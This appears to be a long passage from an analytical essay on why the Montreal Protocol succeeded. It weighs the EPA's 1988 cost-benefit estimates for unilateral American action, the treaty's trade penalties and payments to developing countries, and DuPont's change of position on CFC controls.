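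Large group size alone does not seem to make fines less effective. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of 4 and 40 with the same return and found that fines worked in both, but raised efficiency more in the groups of 40. Reuben and Riedl cite six studies of unequal endowments from 1996 to 2006. Two found that unequal endowments reduced contributions, two that they increased them, and two that they made no difference. This fits Oliver and Marwell's conclusion that inequality has no single effect on collective action.

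### From students to states and firms

The stakes in these experiments are known and do not depend on the players' behaviour. Reuben and Riedl assigned the high return at random, so the difference between 4.21 and 4.50 tokens is a fairly direct estimate of how one large stake affects what the others give. Comparisons between countries are less direct, because countries with large stakes also differ from the rest in wealth, technology and much else.

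The sums, however, were small. Players in Amsterdam and in the German laboratories earned about €14 to €15 on average. With a return of 0.04, a student who gave away the whole €1.20 in one round lost €1.15. People may accept a loss that small but not a serious one, so the experiments probably overstate how much a large group would contribute when the cost is high. Results were similar with cash and course credit, which suggests that the type of reward matters little, but that comparison doesn't test the effect of larger stakes.

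Reactions to inequality may also differ outside universities. Reuben and Riedl cite a study of Colombian villagers in which real income differences made communication less effective. They also cite a study of South African fishermen in which unequal incomes assigned by the experimenters did not make punishment less effective.

Unlike the players, states and firms can also negotiate, sign treaties that depend on others joining, pay one another and restrict trade with those that refuse. The high-return player in Amsterdam had no more tokens than anyone else and could supply at most a third of the group's total, while a dominant player usually has both a large stake and large resources. The result most likely to apply to governments is that a member with a large stake contributes without changing what the others give, because this requires only self-interest. The weak response to fines is less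 likely to apply to them if it came from a sense of unfairness. A government facing a trade restriction may resent it but still comply because refusing would cost more.

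## Whether the United States gained from protecting the ozone layer alone

Whether the United States had a stake in the ozone layer like that of the high-return players in the experiments depends on what its own cuts were worth to it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated this in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which accompanied the rule that put the Montreal Protocol into effect in American law. The analysis compared having no controls with several policies, including one in which the United States made the cuts that the Protocol required and no other country did anything.

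### What the EPA counted

The table gives the costs and benefits to the United States in billions of 1985 dollars. Birdal and Sunstein both take the first two rows from the economist Scott Barrett, who wrote *Montreal v. Kyoto* (1999).

| | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 21 | 1,373 | 1,352 |
| Montreal Protocol | 21 | 3,575 | 3,554 |
| Montreal Protocol, with deeper American cuts | 24 | 3,589 | 3,565 |

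The cost is what Americans would spend up to 2075 on substitutes, recycling and new equipment. Almost all the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths. Without controls, the EPA expected ozone loss to cause about 178 million extra cases of non-melanoma skin cancer and 890,000 of melanoma among Americans born before 2075. About 3.7 million of these people would die. American action alone would prevent roughly 1.2 million of the deaths, while the Protocol would prevent nearly all of them. The EPA valued each prevented death at $3 million.

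Sunstein says the dollar totals cover damage up to 2165, including more than five million deaths, which the Protocol would reduce to about 200,000. The EPA made projections that far ahead, but its totals leave out everyone born from 2075 onwards. They also leave out damage to the immune system, most effects on wildlife and the pain caused by skin cancer.

By these estimates, the United States easily met Olson's condition for a privileged member, FV > C. Acting alone would have brought it a benefit (FV) of 1,373 at a cost (C) of 21, a ratio of about 65 to 1. The last row of the table shows that it would also have gained by going further than the treaty. If it had cut its CFC use by 80 per cent while other countries cut theirs by 50, it would have paid another $3 billion and gained another $14 billion.

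### How wrong the estimates could be

The United States would have gained from acting alone even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold. Much of that margin depends on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. At the EPA's rate of 2 per cent a year, a benefit of $1 million a century from now counts as about $138,000 today, but at 6 per cent it counts as less than $3,000.

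When the EPA used a discount rate of 6 per cent for the Protocol, the benefit fell from 170 times the cost to about 12 times, counting only deaths from cancer. If the ratio for acting alone fell by the same factor, it would drop from 65 to between 4 and 5. It would probably fall by less, because acting alone mainly delays the damage, so more of its benefits come early.

The economist Viscusi argues that governments should discount effects on later generations as they discount effects on living people, and cites ozone regulation as a case where they failed to discount rationally. Sunstein suggests that the low discount rate may reflect some altruism towards future Americans. DeCanio (2003) reports in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that officials knew fairness between generations was an ethical question. Many people who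 paid for the cuts would not live to see most of the benefits. The United States was therefore a privileged member to the extent that one counts later generations as part of the country.

The value placed on a life matters less. The benefits fall almost in proportion to it, but the United States would still have broken even acting alone at a value of about $46,000 per death avoided. Even if avoided deaths had been given no value, it might nearly have broken even. Across the policies the EPA compared, its lowest estimates of the benefits from fewer cataracts and less damage to crops, fish, plastics and ports add up to about $21 billion, although it considered most of these much less certain than the effects on health.

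Costs could also have been higher. The $21 billion estimate assumes that industry would adopt new methods quickly, and the EPA put the cost at up to $40 billion if it did not. The higher cost would by itself reduce the benefit-cost ratio for acting alone from 65 to about 34. Adding a 6 per cent discount rate would reduce it to roughly 2, and halving the value of a life as well would bring the United States close to breaking even. The conclusion therefore holds by a wide margin under any one of these objections, but that margin nearly disappears when they are combined.

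Sunstein also acknowledges that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that the EPA now estimates the Protocol has prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This is well below the agency's 1988 figure, though the difference is far less than sixtyfold.

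Sunstein's global estimates, based on a 1997 Canadian study, are much more modest. They cover only the years to 2060 and put the Protocol's benefits at about $1.1 trillion and its costs at $235 billion, a ratio of less than 5. They suggest that the EPA's very high ratios depend heavily on how far ahead it looked, but they do not show what the United States would have gained by acting alone.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that ozone loss had proved far less serious than people first claimed and that the Protocol's costs were substantial. On the other hand, the EPA's analysis did not account for new evidence from March 1988 that ozone loss was getting worse. In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable.

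The economist James Hammitt, whom Sunstein quotes, thought that even a comparison without numbers was enough to justify regulation, especially given the risk of a global catastrophe. His argument supports the Protocol better than acting alone, because American cuts alone would not have prevented the catastrophe.

### What American cuts would have done for the ozone layer

Birdal gives the EPA's projections of how much ozone the world would lose in each case.

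| Year | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |

American action alone would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss by 2050 but only a fiftieth by 2100, because the EPA expected other countries' emissions to keep growing until the middle of the century.

The delay was still worth a lot to Americans. The risk of skin cancer depends on how much ultraviolet radiation a person receives over a lifetime, so people who spent most of their lives under a thicker ozone layer would benefit even if it later collapsed. Acting alone could therefore produce more than a third of the Protocol's benefits to the United States, even though the ozone layer would be almost as thin in 2100 as if nobody had acted.

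Like the large owner in the property-tax example, the United States would have provided less of the good than the group needed, but for a different reason. It would have run out of its own emissions to cut.

The American share of world CFC use was also shrinking. In a background paper for a cabinet-level meeting in May 1987, officials put it at 27 per cent, down from almost half in the mid-1970s, and concluded that the country could not significantly affect long-term emissions by itself (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987).

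Other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, which is the difference between its benefits under the Protocol and its benefits from acting alone. This is more than 100 times what the United States would spend on its own cuts. A country in this position has a strong reason to pay others to take part or to penalise them if they refuse, and the treaty came to include both payments and trade restrictions. However, the $2.2 trillion is the value of all the other countries' participation combined. One small country's cuts would have been worth very little of it, and the United States had no need to pay for cuts that others would have made anyway.

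Acting first could also have made other countries less likely to join the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that EPA head Lee Thomas said in December 1987 that if the agency imposed the limits independently, some other countries might decide they did not need to join. If he was right, a large member of a group that would gain by acting alone may still do better to wait, because acting first can make it harder to reach an agreement that would benefit it much more.

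### Birdal's and Sunstein's conclusions

Birdal and Sunstein both conclude that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Birdal calls the country the privileged actor and suggests that most other industrial countries would also have gained from acting alone. His model of such a group works like the two-country game with the lower cost, in which every country makes cuts regardless of what the others do.

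The negotiations give some reason to doubt that other industrial countries were in the same position. In 1987 the European Community wanted to freeze emissions, while the United States was proposing to cut them by 95 per cent. European governments may have misjudged their interests, as Sunstein suggests, but Birdal offers no estimates for them comparable to those for the United States.

Sunstein goes further than Birdal, writing that there was no incentive to defect, partly because the United States had essentially complied with the Protocol before it existed. This gives the country too much credit for acting alone. The Protocol required cuts from 1986 levels, and by then the American ban of 1978 had eliminated most CFC aerosols. According to figures officials gave the cabinet, aerosols accounted for only 8,000 of the roughly 224,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in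 1985. Halving its CFC use would require changes in refrigeration, foam and solvents, where cuts were harder.

Between the ban and the treaty, the United States also acted less like a privileged actor than it had in banning aerosols. Sunstein notes that in 1982 some members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983 the United States began to support international controls, but it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing more. The government had made the cheap cuts alone, but it was seeking partners before making expensive ones.

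Sunstein acknowledges that some countries would have cut less, or not at all, without an agreement. A country that wants others to cut but would not do so itself has the incentive to free ride that he says was missing. Some of the United States' partners therefore probably faced a dilemma, even if the United States did not.

Sunstein and Birdal differ mainly over what the American stake explains. Sunstein argues that domestic costs and benefits determined American policy, and that American policy largely determined the success of the agreement. Birdal adds that the United States could punish countries that stayed out, which mattered because some cared less about the ozone layer and might have attracted producers trying to escape the rules. The projections support Birdal on this point. In them, the world still loses 49 per cent of its ozone by 2100 if the United States acts alone, so the American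 stake cannot explain the Protocol's success without some account of why other countries joined.

### What moved the Reagan administration

The EPA published its analysis on 1 August 1988, more than a year after President Reagan approved the American negotiating position and almost four months after he signed the instrument of ratification. Its figures therefore cannot have influenced either decision. The EPA also said that it included the case of the United States acting alone only for comparison, since the Protocol already existed. The estimates are evidence of what the country stood to gain, but evidence of its motives has to come from earlier documents.

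Since November 1986, the government's instructions to its negotiators had called for a freeze followed by cuts of as much as 95 per cent, subject to regular scientific reviews. Early in 1987, officials from several departments, led by Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, tried to reopen the question. They doubted the science, warned of harm to the economy and opposed a second round of cuts, which would have brought the total reduction from 20 per cent to 50. The State Department and the EPA replied that a 20 per cent treaty might be worse than none, because it would make people think they had done enough.

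The Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists that advises the president, then supported the treaty. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo of 15 May, Moore (1987) calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would avoid 992,900 deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. He estimated that this would cost no more than $13 billion and bring benefits worth about 100 times as much. A further 30 per cent cut would avoid another 78,700 deaths, a benefit worth $106 billion. This cut also appeared justified, although its benefits exceeded its costs by much less.

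The council had started out sceptical of regulation, so its support was harder to dismiss than the EPA's. But Moore took the number of deaths from the EPA's risk assessment, so the council's support was not an independent check on the science. The cost estimate was less open to the charge of bias because it came from industry, which had no reason to make regulation look cheap. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost the country about $1 billion by 2000. The background paper for the cabinet-level meeting also warned that measurements of ozone at high altitude exceeded the models' predictions by as much as 30 to 50 per cent, and that the cause of the Antarctic hole was still unknown.

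Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the council's study a "major break" in the debate and said it had swayed some officials who had stayed out of it. DeCanio, a senior economist at the council in 1986 and 1987, also says economic arguments played a significant role. Both men were on the winning side of the debate, but the documents support their accounts at least on the council's own change of position.

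There is less evidence about Reagan himself. On 18 June, the day he met his advisers to discuss the treaty, he wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive thinks the council's study must have played a major part, but calls what happened in between something of a mystery. Benedick gave most of the credit to the Secretary of State, George Shultz, for intervening behind the scenes.

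Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, emphasises other pressures. American companies backed the treaty, Congress strongly supported it, and a presidential election was approaching. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a resolution asking for an automatic cut of at least 50 per cent. Any of these could have led Reagan to make the same choice without the economists' figures. The government had adopted its goal of deep cuts six months before Moore's memo, so the figures more likely helped to defend that policy than to create it.

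Moore's calculation was also about the treaty rather than acting alone, which officials discussed mainly as something to avoid. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court order gave the agency until 1 December 1987 to publish a proposed decision on whether the country needed further controls under the Clean Air Act. The Act set a low threshold for regulation, so the United States might have had to cut its emissions even if the negotiations failed. The officials who briefed the cabinet presented an international agreement partly as a way to spare American companies the disadvantage of rules that their foreign competitors did not face.

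## Why other countries joined the ozone agreement

The EPA projected that if only the United States cut emissions, the ozone layer would be almost as thin in 2100 as with no cuts at all. The Protocol's success therefore depended on two other groups of countries. After the American aerosol ban, European countries had overtaken the United States as the main source of CFC emissions, and Sunstein describes the European Community as firmly opposed to similar rules. Developing countries still used few CFCs, but their use was growing. Governments in either group may have joined because cutting emissions was in their own interest, because the United States pressed them, or because the treaty made staying out worse than joining once enough others had joined.

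### Cuts before the treaty required them

Many countries cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the Protocol required. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, asked whether the cuts of the late 1980s were cooperative. In their model, each government chooses the cut that is best for itself, taking other countries' cuts as given, which game theorists call Nash behaviour. The model implies that countries with a higher national income will cut more, after allowing for differences in how much they value the ozone layer.

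Emissions data seemed to fit this explanation. In a working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) reported that national income and two measures of countries' tastes explained most of the variation in countries' emissions cuts. They concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". They got a different result when they applied the same method to the Helsinki Protocol, which limits sulphur emissions in Europe. They attributed the difference to geography, because sulphur falls more heavily on some countries than on others.

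The link between income and the size of cuts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Protocol set one percentage cut for all developed countries, and the same percentage comes to more tonnes in a large economy than in a small one. Larger economies would therefore have cut more tonnes even if governments had made their cuts only because of the treaty.

The data are also in doubt. Wagner's *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (2009) showed that most of the emission figures were imputed, or estimated by statisticians. If statisticians assume that every country emits 3 kilograms of CFCs per $1,000 of income in one year and 2 kilograms a few years later, each country will appear to have cut its emissions in proportion to its income, whatever it really did. Wagner thought the procedure used had created a false correlation of this kind. When he repeated the analysis with figures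 that countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the cuts were smaller and the positive, linear relationship with income did not hold up.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time would have relied on the World Resources Institute data used in their study. They added that stocks of CFCs that large producers built up before switching to substitutes might distort the UNEP figures. The first point is a reasonable defence of the data as a guide to what governments believed about one another. It is a weaker defence of the data as evidence of what each government did about its own emissions, which the study set out to explain.

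Even accurate data would not show why countries cut early. Sunstein accepts that many did, but points out that the reason may have been that an agreement was coming. Negotiations spread information about the risks, encouraged companies to look for substitutes and gave early cuts symbolic value. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the Protocol increased research and innovation on alternatives, contrary to the common account that substitutes were already available. Some later cuts that look voluntary may therefore have been cheap only because of the treaty. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did more than formalize what countries would have done anyway.

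Expecting a treaty can also lead countries to produce more. A country that must halve its output ends with 50 tonnes if it starts at 100, but with 60 if it first raises its output to 120. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) looked for this effect by estimating how much American production of the two main CFCs rose for every extra tonne produced elsewhere, mostly in Europe and Japan, and vice versa.

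| | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American response to an extra tonne elsewhere | 0.84 tonnes | 0.61 tonnes | 0.58 tonnes |
| Response elsewhere to an extra American tonne | 1.06 tonnes | 1.69 tonnes | 1.78 tonnes |

They calculated that such changes in behaviour added a net 200,000 tonnes to world production in the years just before the Protocol. But this total measures the change since before 1975, most of which had happened by 1982, when foreign producers were taking over markets that American companies had lost. Only the small rise from 1.69 to 1.78 coincides with the negotiations.

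### The American proposal and the European freeze

The United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, while the European Community preferred a limit on CFC production capacity. The Community had agreed in 1980 to cap its own capacity and cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent, so it too was proposing roughly what it had already done. The two sides had not agreed on any controls when governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985.

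When negotiations became serious in December 1986, the United States was asking for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict controls. The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, would accept a freeze but wanted more evidence before going further. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and Sunstein reports that the chemical company ICI strongly influenced the British government. Some Europeans also suspected that American producers had substitutes ready.

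The governments agreed to a 50 per cent cut from 1986 levels by 1998, about halfway between the two positions. They also agreed to limit both production and consumption, so that the rules would not favour one region's companies. A hegemon that could dictate terms would presumably have got closer to 95 per cent. Yet the Europeans had also moved far from their original position. Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations quoted by Sunstein, gave most of the credit to American officials who held to an extreme position for months. Their persistence may have made 50 per cent look moderate. Scientific evidence also suggested that a cut of that size would keep ozone loss very small.

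Part of Europe's shift toward stricter controls had nothing to do with the United States. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the European Community's environment ministers drew up the Community's initial positions. The chair changed every six months, and once Britain was no longer on the committee, the committee could support stricter controls. Britain could still block them in the full committee, which worked by consensus.

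There is little direct evidence that the United States threatened to act alone against other countries. Birdal stresses that it could punish countries that stayed out, but the penalties he analyses are those in the treaty, which all members were to apply. Haas cites two bills on the issue that senators introduced in 1987. In May of that year Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told Senator John Chafee that Chafee's bills had helped to get a strong treaty, but Chafee had asked him directly and it would have been awkward to say no. It is unclear from the exchange whether foreign governments feared what Congress might do or took the bills as a sign that the administration would not back down.

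### What a record of ratifications can show

*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) concluded that most countries had acted "without regard for the actions of other nations" when deciding whether to ratify the ozone agreement. It used a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions in which one country's choice can depend on the choices of others. If pressure worked through trade, a country should have been more likely to ratify when its main trading partners had done so, but the paper found little evidence of this. It also rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, which should have made countries less likely to join when others had ratified.

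This is evidence against the idea that the United States or another big customer got its suppliers to join one by one, but it is not strong evidence against pressure in general. American officials used much of their influence to shape the treaty's terms, before any country could ratify it. All members applied the treaty's trade restrictions, so a government could have responded to the total membership and ignored what its largest trading partner did. Each new member also had two opposing effects on the countries still outside, which may have cancelled out. It made free riding a little more attractive by reducing the damage to the ozone layer, but it also left those countries with fewer trading partners.

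Countries that ratified also did not necessarily cut their emissions. A developing country could ratify and still increase its use of CFCs for ten years. A government that did so contributed little more during those years than one that refused to ratify in order to free ride.

### A penalty that begins once enough countries have joined

The trade restrictions served to bring countries into the treaty and to stop producers from moving to countries outside it. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members banned imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members in January 1990 and exports to them in January 1993. A list that took effect in 1992 extended the import ban to products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs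 but not containing them, a group that then included many electronics and some frozen foods. They dropped the idea in 1993, after an expert panel advised that detecting traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth.

The bans exempted any non-member that could show it was complying fully, so they penalised countries for refusing to control the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign.

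Birdal uses a game to explain how a penalty like this can change what countries do. Each country that joins brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself, at a cost of 3. Without a penalty, joining always leaves a country 1 worse off. The treaty takes effect once a certain number of others, j, have joined, and any country still outside then loses 2. If m other countries have joined, the next country gets

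2(m + 1) − 3 = 2m − 1

by joining. By staying out it gets 2m if m is below j, and 2m − 2 if m has reached j. The table gives the results for one of ten countries when j is 4.

| Number of others that have joined | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins | −1 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| It stays out | 0 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

The game has two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, no country wants to be the first, and all ten get 0. If all have joined, none wants to leave, and each gets 17. No country incurs the penalty in either outcome. The penalty can be smaller than the cost of joining, which is 3. A penalty above 1 is enough to keep countries from leaving, because a country that joins recovers 2 of that cost through its own share of the benefit.

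Some countries must still join first for the group to reach the threshold. Birdal argues that several of them would gain from cutting emissions whatever the others did. If five of the ten countries gain 6 from each cut instead of 2, those five will join without any threat, and the other five will then join to avoid the penalty. The first five act as a critical mass in Oliver and Marwell's sense. One such country would not be enough, because the other nine would see only one member and stay out.

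The Montreal Protocol was to take effect when 11 countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. American officials estimated that the United States accounted for 27 per cent of the world's CFC use, so it could not have met this condition alone. Without it, though, countries with more than nine tenths of the remaining consumption would have had to ratify. The threshold was reachable because consumption was concentrated in a few industrial economies. When the Protocol took effect in January 1989, its members accounted for 83 per cent of world consumption.

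A penalty works only if countries expect others to impose it, but members may free ride on enforcement too. Birdal, following Barrett, argues that the ozone treaty largely avoided this problem. Countries gain from imposing a trade ban if it stops production from moving abroad.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examined what can go wrong when countries tie trade to a public good. In their model, a tariff on countries that do not contribute can create the same two stable outcomes as in Birdal's game, but those countries may retaliate, which makes the link to trade less likely to help. They also ran a laboratory experiment with two ways of deciding whether to make the link. In one, a single player's vote was enough to impose it on everybody. In the other, it took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted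 for it.

Players attempted the link more often when one vote was enough, but they were then less likely to coordinate on contributing. Groups did better overall when the link needed a majority. This suggests that a penalty written into a treaty with a threshold is safer than the same penalty imposed by one state. However, the countries in the model are identical, so it doesn't cover a state with a very large market, which might be able to get others past the tipping point by itself.

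There is some evidence that the Protocol worked as the game implies. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) studied when countries ratified it, using a model in which existing members can speed up or delay other countries' decisions. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early ratification by some countries caused others to follow because of the trade restrictions. This conflicts with Beron and colleagues' conclusion. Ratification dates are better evidence on this point because nearly all countries eventually ratified, and a yes-or-no measure has the same value for a country that joined at once as for one that held out for several years.

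The OECD was more cautious because the treaty used several measures at once for the same purpose, which makes their effects hard to separate. A country that joined after 1990 may have feared the trade ban, wanted financial help, or both. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries ratified the Protocol's later amendments faster when they were liberalising trade. This association may arise because governments that open their markets are more willing to sign treaties generally.

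The Protocol lets a member withdraw after four years, but none ever has, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In Birdal's game, a country that left a full group would lose 1. In practice, countries probably have even less reason to leave now, because one that has replaced its old equipment gains little from being allowed to use CFCs again.

### Time and money for developing countries

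Developing countries had less reason than the United States to protect the ozone layer for their own sake. Sunstein suggests that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatened light-skinned people, so countries whose people mostly had darker skin stood to gain less. China and India also objected on grounds of fairness, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs.

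The Protocol gave a grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. These countries could increase their use, up to a limit, to meet "basic domestic needs", and developed countries could produce extra CFCs to supply them. Joining therefore required little of such a country at first, while staying out would cut it off from its suppliers.

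The delay had drawbacks. In 1997 a group of African countries complained that imports of used refrigerators and other old equipment were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology. They wanted controls on exports of this equipment, but the other members agreed only to recommend such controls.

The Multilateral Fund offered money as well. The OECD gives the following budgets.

| Years | Budget |
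|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China and India |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |

In Birdal's game, a payment of just over 1 has the same effect on a reluctant country's choice as a penalty of just over 1. The payment also works before the threshold is reached and leaves the country better off, but somebody has to provide the money. The Protocol used both payments and penalties, and its rich members could afford the payments. The Fund's budgets for these nine years total about $1.3 billion. By the EPA's figures, the participation of all other countries, rich and poor, was worth $2.2 trillion to the United States, more than a thousand times as much. The World Bank's projects under the Fund cost roughly $5,000 for each tonne of annual use they were meant to eliminate.

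The extra $80 million is the best evidence that money influenced who joined, since members set it aside for China and India. Those two countries could bargain because their future emissions might have undone much of what everyone else achieved. Small countries had no such leverage, and the trade ban was probably a stronger reason for them to join than money.

The United States shared control of the Fund with other countries. Rich countries contributed according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and an executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones decided how to spend the money. If the members could not reach a consensus, a decision needed the support of two thirds of each group. Payment was slow, however. By mid-1997 the UN Development Programme, one of four agencies carrying out the work, had spent only $62 million of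 the $158 million in its programme.

### How scientists changed what the leading players wanted

These explanations mostly take each government's aims as given, but some aims changed within a few years. In 1987 the European Community wanted only a freeze, but by 1990 it wanted a timetable for ending the use of CFCs. Haas attributes much of the change in policy to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem. Its members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write policy. Some persuaded individual decision-makers, and others gained control of the channels through which governments made decisions.

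In his account, the scientists had their greatest effect by influencing just two players, the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two had changed course, other governments and companies had to reconsider their own policies, even if the scientists had not persuaded them. A dominant player was important partly because a small network could reach it, while persuading every government separately would have taken far longer.

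Haas based his account on documents and more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. Interviews are good for tracing who persuaded whom, but participants in a success may overstate their own role. Haas also has to explain why European governments, with access to the same published research, stayed unconvinced for a decade after 1974. Part of the answer may be that the evidence improved. A large international assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause serious ozone loss, and another in 1988 found that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

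Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, doubt that any one or two factors explain the agreement. They emphasise that scientific advances, the small number of major producers and the availability of substitutes worked together with the treaty's own rules. One successful treaty is not enough to establish which of these factors were necessary. The influence of science and commercial interest is especially hard to separate for DuPont, which supported international controls soon after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, when it also had reason to expect a market for substitutes.

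## What DuPont wanted and what its change of position did

DuPont sold CFCs under the trade name Freon and made more of them than any other company. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It opposed limits on CFCs for about twelve years, then supported a worldwide limit in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. DuPont said it had followed the science, while others thought it had seen a chance to sell something more profitable.

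### A large share of a poor business

Freon mattered less to DuPont than these shares suggest. Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins.

Many of the business's troubles began with spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk before any federal ban. American producers were left with more capacity than they needed and could not raise prices, which stayed flat for over a decade after inflation.

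European producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their aerosol customers because their governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that the ban cost American producers 20 per cent of the global market. The estimate probably attributes too much of the loss to the ban, since consumers had started to abandon CFC sprays before it took effect. Even so, DuPont had experienced restrictions that its foreign competitors did not face.

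The ban's effect on emissions is also disputed. In questions from March 1987, included in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), Commerce Department officials argued that the ban had not reduced emissions and that acting alone again would work no better. DuPont, however, had said in 1986 that world production fell after the United States and some other countries restricted aerosols, and stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

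### From resistance to a freeze

After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It asked the government to wait two or three years for the results, and with other companies it put $3 million to $5 million into academic studies. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's strategy, adds that a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" about two weeks after the company advertised its promise in the New York Times. The science was uncertain, but waiting also let DuPont keep selling CFCs.

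DuPont supported some environmental laws. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became its chief executive in 1974, thought industry did better by helping to write legislation than by fighting it. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress on a law about testing new chemicals, and in 1980 it broke with the rest of the industry to support a law on cleaning up waste sites. But when the EPA proposed that year to regulate CFCs in products other than aerosols, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an association of producers and users, to resist the plan.

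Falkner estimates that DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. It dropped this research in the early 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe give two reasons besides the high cost of the substitutes: the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration did not want more regulation. Politics probably mattered more than the new estimates, because these appeared in 1982 and 1983, and Dugoua found that manufacturers had ended their research by about 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of rules that would make anyone buy them.

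In June 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole, DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mac McFarland reviewed the evidence again. They knew from industry data that growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols. Their models showed significant ozone loss under almost every assumption about future growth. They advised limiting production to its current level, and senior managers agreed. EPA officials were then saying that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

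DuPont announced its new position that September, after the Alliance had taken a similar one. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that emissions of three to five times the current level would cause significant ozone loss. It therefore supported a worldwide limit under the Vienna Convention, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It also asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements.

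DuPont's own models supported a cap on growth, so the science can explain why the company accepted one. It explains less well why DuPont changed its mind in 1986, because the company still thought it would take many years to understand the problem properly. The biggest change was in the likelihood of American regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the ozone hole as a political trigger, even though scientists did not yet know its cause.

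DuPont's new position was also limited. In a reply to a journalist that appears in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the historian Edward Parson says American producers had accepted only something like a freeze and "screamed bloody murder" during the negotiations about a 50 per cent cut. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, compared with the EPA's ten. It finally supported the Protocol because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law, and because American officials could assure it that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

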